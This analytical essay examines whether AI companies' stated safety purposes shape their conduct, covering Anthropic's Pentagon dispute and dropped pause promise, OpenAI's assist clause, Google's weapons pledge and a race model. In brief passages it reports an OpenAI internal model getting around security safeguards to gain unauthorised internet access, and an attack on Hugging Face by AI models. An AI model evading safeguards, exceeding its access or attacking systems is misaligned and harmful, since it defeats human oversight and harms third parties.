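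In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness group, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI. In Claims Journal, Alnoor Ebrahim cites a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team too. OpenAI called that change a routine reorganisation. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, described a broader shift from research towards commercial products during her years at the company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

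Closing a team does not prove that its work has stopped. OpenAI continued to publish safety research, and researchers spread across a company can influence more products than a separate group can. The computing pledge is stronger evidence because it specified an amount. OpenAI invoked its purpose when it made the pledge, and keeping it would have been expensive. But the team's leaders had no right to the computing power they had been promised, so they could only ask for it or resign.

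OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now has a formal power that the team lacked. Its chair testified that the committee had twice requested delays, but nobody has disclosed what they cost.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic faced its most expensive known choice in February 2026, over what the US military could use Claude for. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes it in detail, and neither side disputed most of that account.

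US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the agencies use Claude for much that it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

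On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

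#### What did the refusal cost?

Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood, could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had a reason to stress the harm in a lawsuit, but the fear had a basis. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

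Anthropic has probably lost less so far than it feared, because Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The case is still just as strong as evidence, because when Amodei refused, he knew what Hegseth had threatened and could not have known that a judge would step in.

Anthropic may have suffered more for speaking publicly than for refusing. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She found that the private negotiations had been respectful and that the Pentagon had been free to choose another supplier. If she is right, Anthropic might have lost little more than its government contracts if it had refused quietly.

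Another court has since sided with the government, in Anthropic's challenge to a separate designation made under a different statute. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

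#### Did the purpose cause it?

At the time, Amodei gave a technical reason and a political one. He said that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without human control, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He wrote in his public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. The company appealed to its purpose only later, arguing in a court declaration that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

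This is close enough to meet the timing condition. Anthropic's certificate commits it to developing AI responsibly. A developer with that commitment is applying it when it refuses to supply a model for a task it considers unsafe, whether or not it quotes the certificate.

The condition about power is harder to satisfy. Amodei conducted the negotiations himself, and there is no public evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board made him hold out. Anthropic's status as a PBC gave its directors some protection from stockholders, but directors of an ordinary company could also have defended the refusal as a way to protect the product's reputation.

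In court, Anthropic relied on freedom of speech, the right to a fair process and the limits on what government agencies may do. These protect an ordinary corporation just as well, so Anthropic did not need its stated purpose to make these arguments.

OpenAI's response to the same customer makes it even harder to explain the companies' decisions by their legal form. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. Altman said the agreement reflected the same concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei told his staff that its protections were "safety theater". Whoever is right about the protections, Anthropic took the greater commercial risk, even though its directors may balance the mission against profit and OpenAI's must consider only the mission on safety questions.

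### Which models has Anthropic held back?

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. It said in 2023 that it chose to use the model for safety research first, and released it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. While Claude was unreleased, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million users within two months, according to Fan and Nguyen.

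Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot when it delayed its release in 2022. Its founders could not have known this at the time, because nobody had yet shown that such a product would sell, and they explained the delay publicly only after ChatGPT had succeeded. The decision fits Anthropic's purpose well, but the public evidence does not show how much the founders thought they were giving up. The trust did not yet exist, so nobody outside the company's management could have insisted on the delay.

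The narrow release of Mythos Preview is better documented. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive cybersecurity. It said at the time that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made a general release dangerous. No one has estimated how many sales Anthropic lost by limiting the release.

Limiting Mythos also had benefits for Anthropic. The company had briefed senior officials about the model before it let outsiders use it, and it later committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei was discussing Mythos with the White House, which had banned his company's products in February. Lin cites press reports from around then that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. The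 decision helped to repair poor relations with the government that were costing Anthropic money, though none of this shows that the company limited the model for political reasons.

In June 2026 Anthropic took two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Because the company was obeying the government, the withdrawal is not evidence that its own purpose restrained it.

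### What became of the promise to pause?

Anthropic's most demanding promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. The policy led to some costly precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra security and with filters against helping people make biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough for the policy to require them. But Anthropic never announced that it had stopped training a model because of the policy.

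In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without the unconditional promise. In it, Anthropic distinguishes the precautions it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company also promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

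Anthropic's explanation was that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because less careful developers would then determine how fast AI advanced. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company also acknowledged that tests of dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had expected, and that governments had been slow to regulate.

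Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when rivals are catching up, because a company that is comfortably ahead loses little by pausing. Under the new version, a developer in second place with a dangerous model would not have to delay. However, Anthropic publicly announced and explained the change, and outsiders may learn more from the new reports than from a promise whose conditions nobody could measure.

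The board could amend the policy, including the promise to pause, after consulting the trust but without its consent. The trustees did not object in public. Anthropic used its purpose to justify dropping the promise, its costliest commitment, in the same month that it risked billions of dollars over two limits on military use. Those limits covered how customers use a finished model, while the promise to pause could have stopped Anthropic from building the next one, on which its whole business depends.

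### Google's weapons pledge

Google is a useful comparison because it has no special legal purpose and has also turned down military work. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles and pledged in them not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

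That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. Google might have lost anyway without those certifications, so it gave up less than the contract's full value. Still, an ordinary for-profit company had given up a chance at military revenue and cited its published principles when it did so.

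The principles gave nobody at Google legal power. The employees had influence because they were hard to replace, and OpenAI's staff used the same kind of influence five years later to bring back Altman.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google kept more general promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. By December 2025 the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini to its staff on GenAI.mil, the platform also at issue in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic.

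DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its work on artificial general intelligence, according to *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (ProMarket, 2024). No public record shows the board stopping a project. The article argues that nobody can effectively enforce a social purpose inside a traditional company. The pledge supports this view, because Google could drop it without asking shareholders, regulators or the employees who had won it.

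Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons have little more legal protection than Google's pledge had. The limits appear in its usage policy and contracts, not in its certificate of incorporation, so Anthropic's managers could drop them as Google dropped its pledge.

### Do all developers end up following the market?

| Decision | Costly? | Purpose invoked at the time? | Power because of the purpose? | How long did it last? |
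|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Yes | Yes, but the stated reason was candour | Yes | Five days |
| OpenAI pledges computing power for safety, 2023 | Yes, if kept | Yes | No | The team closed after ten months |
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Perhaps | No public record | No | About a year |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in substance | Only legal protection for directors | Still in dispute in November 2026 |
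| Google turns down military work, 2018 | Yes | Its AI principles | No | Until 2025 |

Only the directors who dismissed Altman clearly got their power from a stated purpose, and their decision lasted the shortest time. The longer-lasting refusals came from executives who were themselves willing to refuse or whose staff had persuaded them to. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a formal right to decide has little effect without the support of the people who run the company.

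Maroussia Lévesque reached a harsher conclusion in *Coming Soon* (2026), which the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, published in November. She found that business structure alone does not force developers to live up to their missions. She compared the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. The three differ in legal form, and OpenAI has changed its own twice, so she could look for differences both between companies and over time.

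Lévesque's explanation is the cost of AI. Developers need ever more money to train and run their models, and those that depend on investors have to keep them satisfied. Even Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, though she adds that listings give activists new tools as shareholders and under securities law.

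The computing pledge, the lost promise to pause and the end of Google's weapons pledge all fit this account, although the need to raise money explains Google's case less well. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, so if the need for money were what led developers to abandon their purposes, Google's pledge should have been the easiest to keep. Competition for customers and influence seems to have mattered more for Google.

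Lévesque's claim that money wins every conflict with the mission goes further. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a counterexample, unless one argues that it was good for business in the long run because it impressed customers and employees. That may be true, but the same argument could be made about any sacrifice by treating it as an investment in reputation, and then no company's conduct could count against the claim.

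#### How much can three companies show?

Three companies are a small sample, and they differ in much more than legal form. Google is decades old and has many other businesses, while Anthropic began in 2021 with safety as its selling point. Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self removes some of these differences but adds others. Between 2019 and 2025 it changed from a research laboratory into a company with hundreds of millions of users, so its conduct would probably have changed even if its legal form had not.

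Outsiders also see only some of the decisions. They hear about conflicts that lead to resignations, lawsuits or leaks, and those are mostly conflicts in which somebody felt the company had put other interests ahead of its mission. If an executive abandons a risky product at an early meeting because it does not fit the mission, no one outside may learn of it. Companies can also bias the record in the other direction by publicising their sacrifices and keeping quiet about safety work they have cut. The trial brought out memos and testimony about one week at OpenAI in 2023, but comparable records for most other decisions remain private.

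Nobody can observe what each company would have done without its purpose, and this is the most serious gap. The Pentagon's demand comes closest to an experiment because several developers faced the same demand after Hegseth ordered his department in January 2026 to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

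If special legal forms made developers more cautious, OpenAI should have been at least as reluctant as Anthropic. It wasn't, which counts against the idea that legal form decides the outcome. Anthropic's refusal doesn't show whether its legal form mattered, because the same people chose the form and decided to refuse. Its founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, wrote a purpose that reflected those concerns, and still run the company. They might have refused the Pentagon just as firmly if they had run an ordinary corporation.

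## Does a safety purpose tell a developer to slow down or to stay ahead?

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, arguing that a careful company that stopped alone could make the world less safe. In November it delayed training its next generation of models, also for safety reasons. A purpose of benefiting humanity could justify either decision. The choice between them depends on how much good a careful developer does at the front of the field, and how much harm it does by speeding up the whole field.

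### The case for staying at the frontier

Developers who want to be both safe and competitive usually argue as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one careful company builds it.
2. A careful developer with leading models can make AI safer through its research, its example to other companies and its influence on the law.
3. A developer that falls behind loses most of that influence.
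4. A developer whose purpose is to benefit humanity therefore has to compete.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued briefly for staying ahead, writing that advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's chief executive makes the argument much more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he explains that the company's founders expected it to lower the risk from everyone's AI, not just from its own.

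#### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

Several companies can already build very capable models, and Amodei thinks the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them quit, the others would probably soon reach the same point. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

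In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He argues that technology follows money and that regulation changes what makes money. Amodei can reply that a company cannot regulate its rivals, and that he has asked Congress to do it.

That reply works for a company deciding whether to quit, but not for one deciding how fast to go. Amodei himself writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because developers, including Anthropic, use AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic therefore helps set the pace, and can't assume that AI would have advanced just as fast without it.

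#### Does a careful leader make AI safer?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares doing safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Safety researchers can learn far more from current models, which is a reason for them to work with the strongest ones.

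He also believes in a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to compete for staff and customers. Many recruits have told him they joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety practices, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks the improvement in safety practices doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence, because he considers even the industry's best practices badly inadequate. He also worries that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get hired, which would give rivals a false idea of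 what engineers want.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. His recruiting story is hard to check because he doesn't name the companies or the practices. The access that developers give to outside evaluators is a better-documented example. Anthropic promised evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments in November. That order fits Amodei's theory, but OpenAI had a strong reason of its own after its models attacked Hugging Face, and a White House accord had urged the whole industry to take similar steps.

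Competition also lowers standards. Anthropic had hoped to raise other developers' standards, but it moved closer to theirs when it dropped its promise to pause, citing less careful rivals. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

#### Does a developer lose its influence if it falls behind?

In a footnote, Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top still works when a developer is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to settle for second place or a tie for first.

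Anthropic's own goals do not require it to lead either. In its public benefit report, Anthropic measures its progress against five goals. The first two are that someone solves the technical problems of AI safety and that safety becomes a universal practice backed by law. A company in second place could work towards both. Outside evaluators weaken the premise further, because an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models but doesn't sell them, can study the strongest models if developers give it access.

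A developer could answer that evaluators need permission, which a careless leading developer might refuse. It could add that customers pay for the best models and that their money funds safety research. This second argument has some force for Anthropic, which has made enormous commitments to buy computing power and might not be able to pay if it lost its customers. The disagreement is about how quickly a company loses influence as it falls behind. If a company six months behind keeps most of its influence, it has little reason to race.

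#### When would the argument tell a company to stop?

Even if all the premises hold, they only support staying close enough to the front to have influence, which doesn't require being first. Amodei insists that his "Race to the Top" is not a contest to build a safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe one.

But the argument has no natural stopping point. However dangerous the next model is, a developer can say that a less careful company would handle it worse. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would change his mind, and Anthropic would judge that evidence itself. The argument's supporters also get rich by following it. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to want developers to write down a stopping point in advance, as OpenAI did in 2018, before they know how much they would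 lose by stopping.

### The assist clause

OpenAI promised in its Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

The promise is unusually concrete for a mission statement, but most of its terms are open.

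| Words in the clause | What OpenAI left open |
|---|---|
| "value-aligned, safety-conscious" | Whose values count, how much safety is enough, and who decides |
| "comes close" | Any fixed threshold |
| "before we do" | Whether the promise applies when OpenAI is just as close |
| "stop competing" | Whether OpenAI would stop training models, selling them, or both |
| "start assisting" | Whether it would lend staff, computing power, money or only advice |
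| "case-by-case agreements" | What happens if the other project declines |

#### What would trigger it?

OpenAI gives only one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It says only that a typical condition "might be" this, so a rival could meet it without obliging OpenAI to act.

Read literally, the example demands a lot. If the rival's chance of success were just over one half, OpenAI would have to give up its business to help a project that had nearly an even chance of not building AGI within those two years. It would also have to step aside early, while its own products were still selling well.

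The words "before we do" are harder to apply. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and puts its own chance at 60%. The rival fits the example of when the clause applies, but OpenAI can say it expects to get there first. Developers only a few months apart will often have similar chances, and each will know more about its own unreleased models than about anyone else's. The clause is therefore easiest to apply when one project is far ahead, although OpenAI wrote it out of concern about a close race.

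#### Who decides, and can anyone enforce it?

OpenAI's Charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a direct competitor is safe and well-intentioned enough to deserve OpenAI's help, so its own directors would have to decide. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but its chief executive has called OpenAI's protections in a military contract "safety theater", and several of OpenAI's directors have investments that would lose value if OpenAI withdrew. The mission-only rule would require the directors to disregard those investments if they treated the matter as a safety issue, but if they treated it as a business decision, they could weigh the huge losses to stockholders.

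A rival could not sue for the promised help, because it has no contract with OpenAI. California's attorney general has a stronger position, since OpenAI agreed in the 2025 memorandum that its PBC would use the Charter's principles. He could argue that directors who never discussed the clause were not using it. If they had discussed it, he would find it much harder to prove that they reached the wrong answer. They could point to the soft wording of the trigger, or to the Charter's other principle that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge. The clause could therefore force OpenAI to discuss whether to stop competing, but probably could not force it to stop.

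#### Would antitrust law allow it?

Antitrust law would be another obstacle, even for willing rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who simply agree not to compete. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop building models, but the "case-by-case agreements" in which it would settle the terms with the other project might violate the Act.

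Good intentions would not be much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The US Supreme Court held that a group cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. OpenAI's reason for the assist clause is very close to the argument the Court rejected.

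The companies could try a merger, which regulators would review, or a narrow joint research project, which courts treat more leniently. Neither is quite what OpenAI promised. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination between developers are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

#### What has OpenAI said about it lately?

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but its leaders now emphasise other remedies. Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no equivalent of the clause. Euronews (2026) quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". His solution was to share the technology widely, so that nobody has the ring. This conflicts with the clause, under which OpenAI would help a single project build AGI first.

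Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits would restrain both OpenAI and its rivals, whereas the assist clause would require OpenAI to give up its own attempt.

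### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show why the distance between competitors matters so much. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

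A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. With an enmity of 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

#### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the follower's, and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.4. That gives the follower almost a 40% chance of a success worth 1, or nearly 0.4 on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.3 on average. The follower does better by cutting safety, so the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

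This continues until the leader's safety falls to 0.4. To win at that point, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5), so the follower has nothing to gain by cutting further. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

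safety = lead ÷ enmity

With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.2 gives 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, so the leader can choose complete safety. This is because the follower no longer minds losing so much that it would take the risk to avoid it.

Enmity in this sense is a good measure of how seriously a developer takes its purpose of benefiting humanity. A company that cared only about the outcome would value a rival's safe success as highly as its own. OpenAI came close to this in its Charter, where it said that helping others to succeed would also fulfill its mission. Developers who think that only they can be trusted, or who fear that an authoritarian government will win, have high enmity even if their motives are good.

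#### What does the model imply for a careful developer?

The formula supports the frontier argument for a company that is already ahead, as long as it uses its lead for safety, but counts against the argument for the company in second place. If a careful follower speeds up to gain influence over safety and halves the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, with the enmity still at 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

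The assist clause does much better. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and an enmity of 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival, so its safety level is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If the second team stops competing and joins the leader, the nearest rival is 0.5 behind, and the leader can be completely safe. If the third team joins instead, and adds nothing to the leader's capability, the risk stays at 60%. A clause like OpenAI's therefore helps most when the runner-up uses it, but the runner-up also has the most to lose by doing so. Armstrong and colleagues likewise consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

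They also found that information can be dangerous. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5 and random capabilities between 0 and 0.5.

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster, two teams | Average chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

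Ignorance is always the safest of the three, because a team that can see a close rival, or its own weakness, has a reason to take less care over safety. This is awkward for people who want developers to publish more about their models, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also prevent the trust that agreements need. A developer could let outsiders check its safety practices without telling competitors how capable its next model is.

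#### What does the model assume?

In the model, teams race to a single finish line, and the first to cross it determines what happens to everyone. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team's capability is a matter of luck, every precaution slows a team down, and all the teams are equally hostile to one another. They can't make binding agreements, and no government can punish them for skipping precautions.

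Actual developers release a series of AI models, and a safer one may sell better, which would make precautions less of a disadvantage than the theoretical model implies. Developers can also publish safety research that protects their rivals' users. But a developer can do damage without winning anything, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The theoretical model therefore helps show which changes raise or lower the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts for any real company.

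### What will Anthropic do alone?

In June 2026 Anthropic took the position that it would not stop alone. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described a report the company published that month as urging a global pause. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reported that the company thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require agreement between "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". The following month, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government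 to prepare for such coordination. They wanted the government to be able to "pace" research in which AI does most of the work.

Amodei went a little further in September. He wrote that AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that developers must slow the pace at which AI improves. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz found the same position in the company's October filing for investors, where everything beyond the evaluators depended on the rest of the industry.

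By the end of November, Anthropic had started to slow down on its own. The table lists the changes it made, as reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), alongside the steps that need other people.

| Step | Who has to take part? | Position on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic | Under way |
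| Delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models | Anthropic | Moved from November to January at the earliest |
| Hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Anthropic | Some launches have slipped |
| Wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on better models | Anthropic | An experiment that may grow longer |
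| Move technical staff from capabilities to safety and security | Anthropic | Dozens moved, and more than 100 moving |
| Limit how fast AI can improve AI, and pace the frontier as a whole | All US frontier developers, by law | Proposed to Congress |
| Coordinate on safety with China | Governments | Proposed |

The six-week pretraining delay is the clearest case so far of Anthropic moving slowly, an option its founders reserved in the prospectus. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. He says that no security incident prompted the delay, that Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it will wait longer if it has not made enough progress by January. In the terms of the race model, Anthropic is giving up part of its lead for safety.

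Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had just raised enough money to afford it. He has not claimed that the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the certificate required it, and nothing that has been made public prevents him from ending it early. Not all rivals have slowed down. The day before his announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improving AI for a large improvement in its Gemini models.

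The delay also weakens Anthropic's earlier argument. In February and June the company stressed that one developer could achieve little by stopping. In November it slowed down without stopping, which is a much smaller sacrifice and still gives its safety staff more time. Amodei continues to call a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace. He agrees that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A speed limit could suit the leader, because companies behind it would have less chance to catch up. Amodei's proposal for a federal law partly meets the objection about self-regulation, since Congress would write the rules. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most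 areas, which a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have less reason to support.

#### What does Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI until the process sustains itself. Amodei wants Congress to limit this process.

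Anthropic added to its warnings in an amended filing on 2 November, described in the Chinese news report *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026). It told investors that AI could improve its models faster than its staff can develop and test safeguards for them. It said it might soon reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up research, though no existing model had done so. It did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became possible, and it was considering changing its policy to keep people in charge. By the end of the month, Constantin reports, Anthropic had said that it met this threshold.

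The 14-day wait is a compromise between the business plan and the warning. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every three months, the wait would be about 15% of the time between models, which would slow the loop but not stop it. Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

Anthropic disclosed in the same amended filing that it had in the past failed to notice promptly when its research sped up a great deal, and it warned that this could happen again. This is a more basic difficulty, because the company can't reliably limit the pace of its research if it learns what that pace was only afterwards. The evaluators it has let in could help, but only if they track the pace of research as well as test finished models.

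## What follows if a purpose puts winning first?

A race-first purpose is a stated aim that ranks beating rivals to powerful AI above building it safely. No leading developer is known to have one in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote humanity's benefit into theirs, and Alphabet and Meta have no special purpose. The published missions don't mention winning either. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, quoted the missions of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic and complained that such vague aims "can be used to justify almost any course of action". If he is right, a company that wants to race can do so without changing its certificate.

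### Where does the language of winning appear?

Developers appeal to the need to win when they write to governments. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as complying with its AI rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He argued that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and gain from any that burdened their American competitors. He compared the situation to the Space Race and urged California to "play to win when it comes to national security interests".

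These phrases do not amount to a race-first purpose. Lehane wanted California to play to win, and in the same letter he said that OpenAI intended to sign the European code. But he also used OpenAI's mission, which concerns all of humanity, as a reason for one group of countries to prevail. He wrote that AI built on democratic values, including safety standards, was "foundational" to achieving that mission.

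Anthropic makes a milder version of the argument to investors. According to Nolan, the company warns in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and commits to working with free societies against this. The prospectus does not rank that aim above safety.

The US government has gone much further. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Industry groups adopted the same language. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes praise from the American Innovators Network, which represents smaller technology companies, for "securing America's dominance in this critical technological race".

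The plan still addresses safety by recommending research into how AI models work and how to control them, better tests of their abilities, and precautions against biological weapons. It has no legal force over companies. The law firm McDermott calls its contents nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*.

Still, the wish to stay ahead has already affected a decision about safety. On 21 May 2026, President Trump refused to sign an executive order on advanced AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that the draft would have required a 90-day government review before a model was released, although Fortune describes the draft as voluntary. The order Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary. Under its text, in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), developers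 can choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and the section that sets out this arrangement cannot be used to create mandatory licensing.

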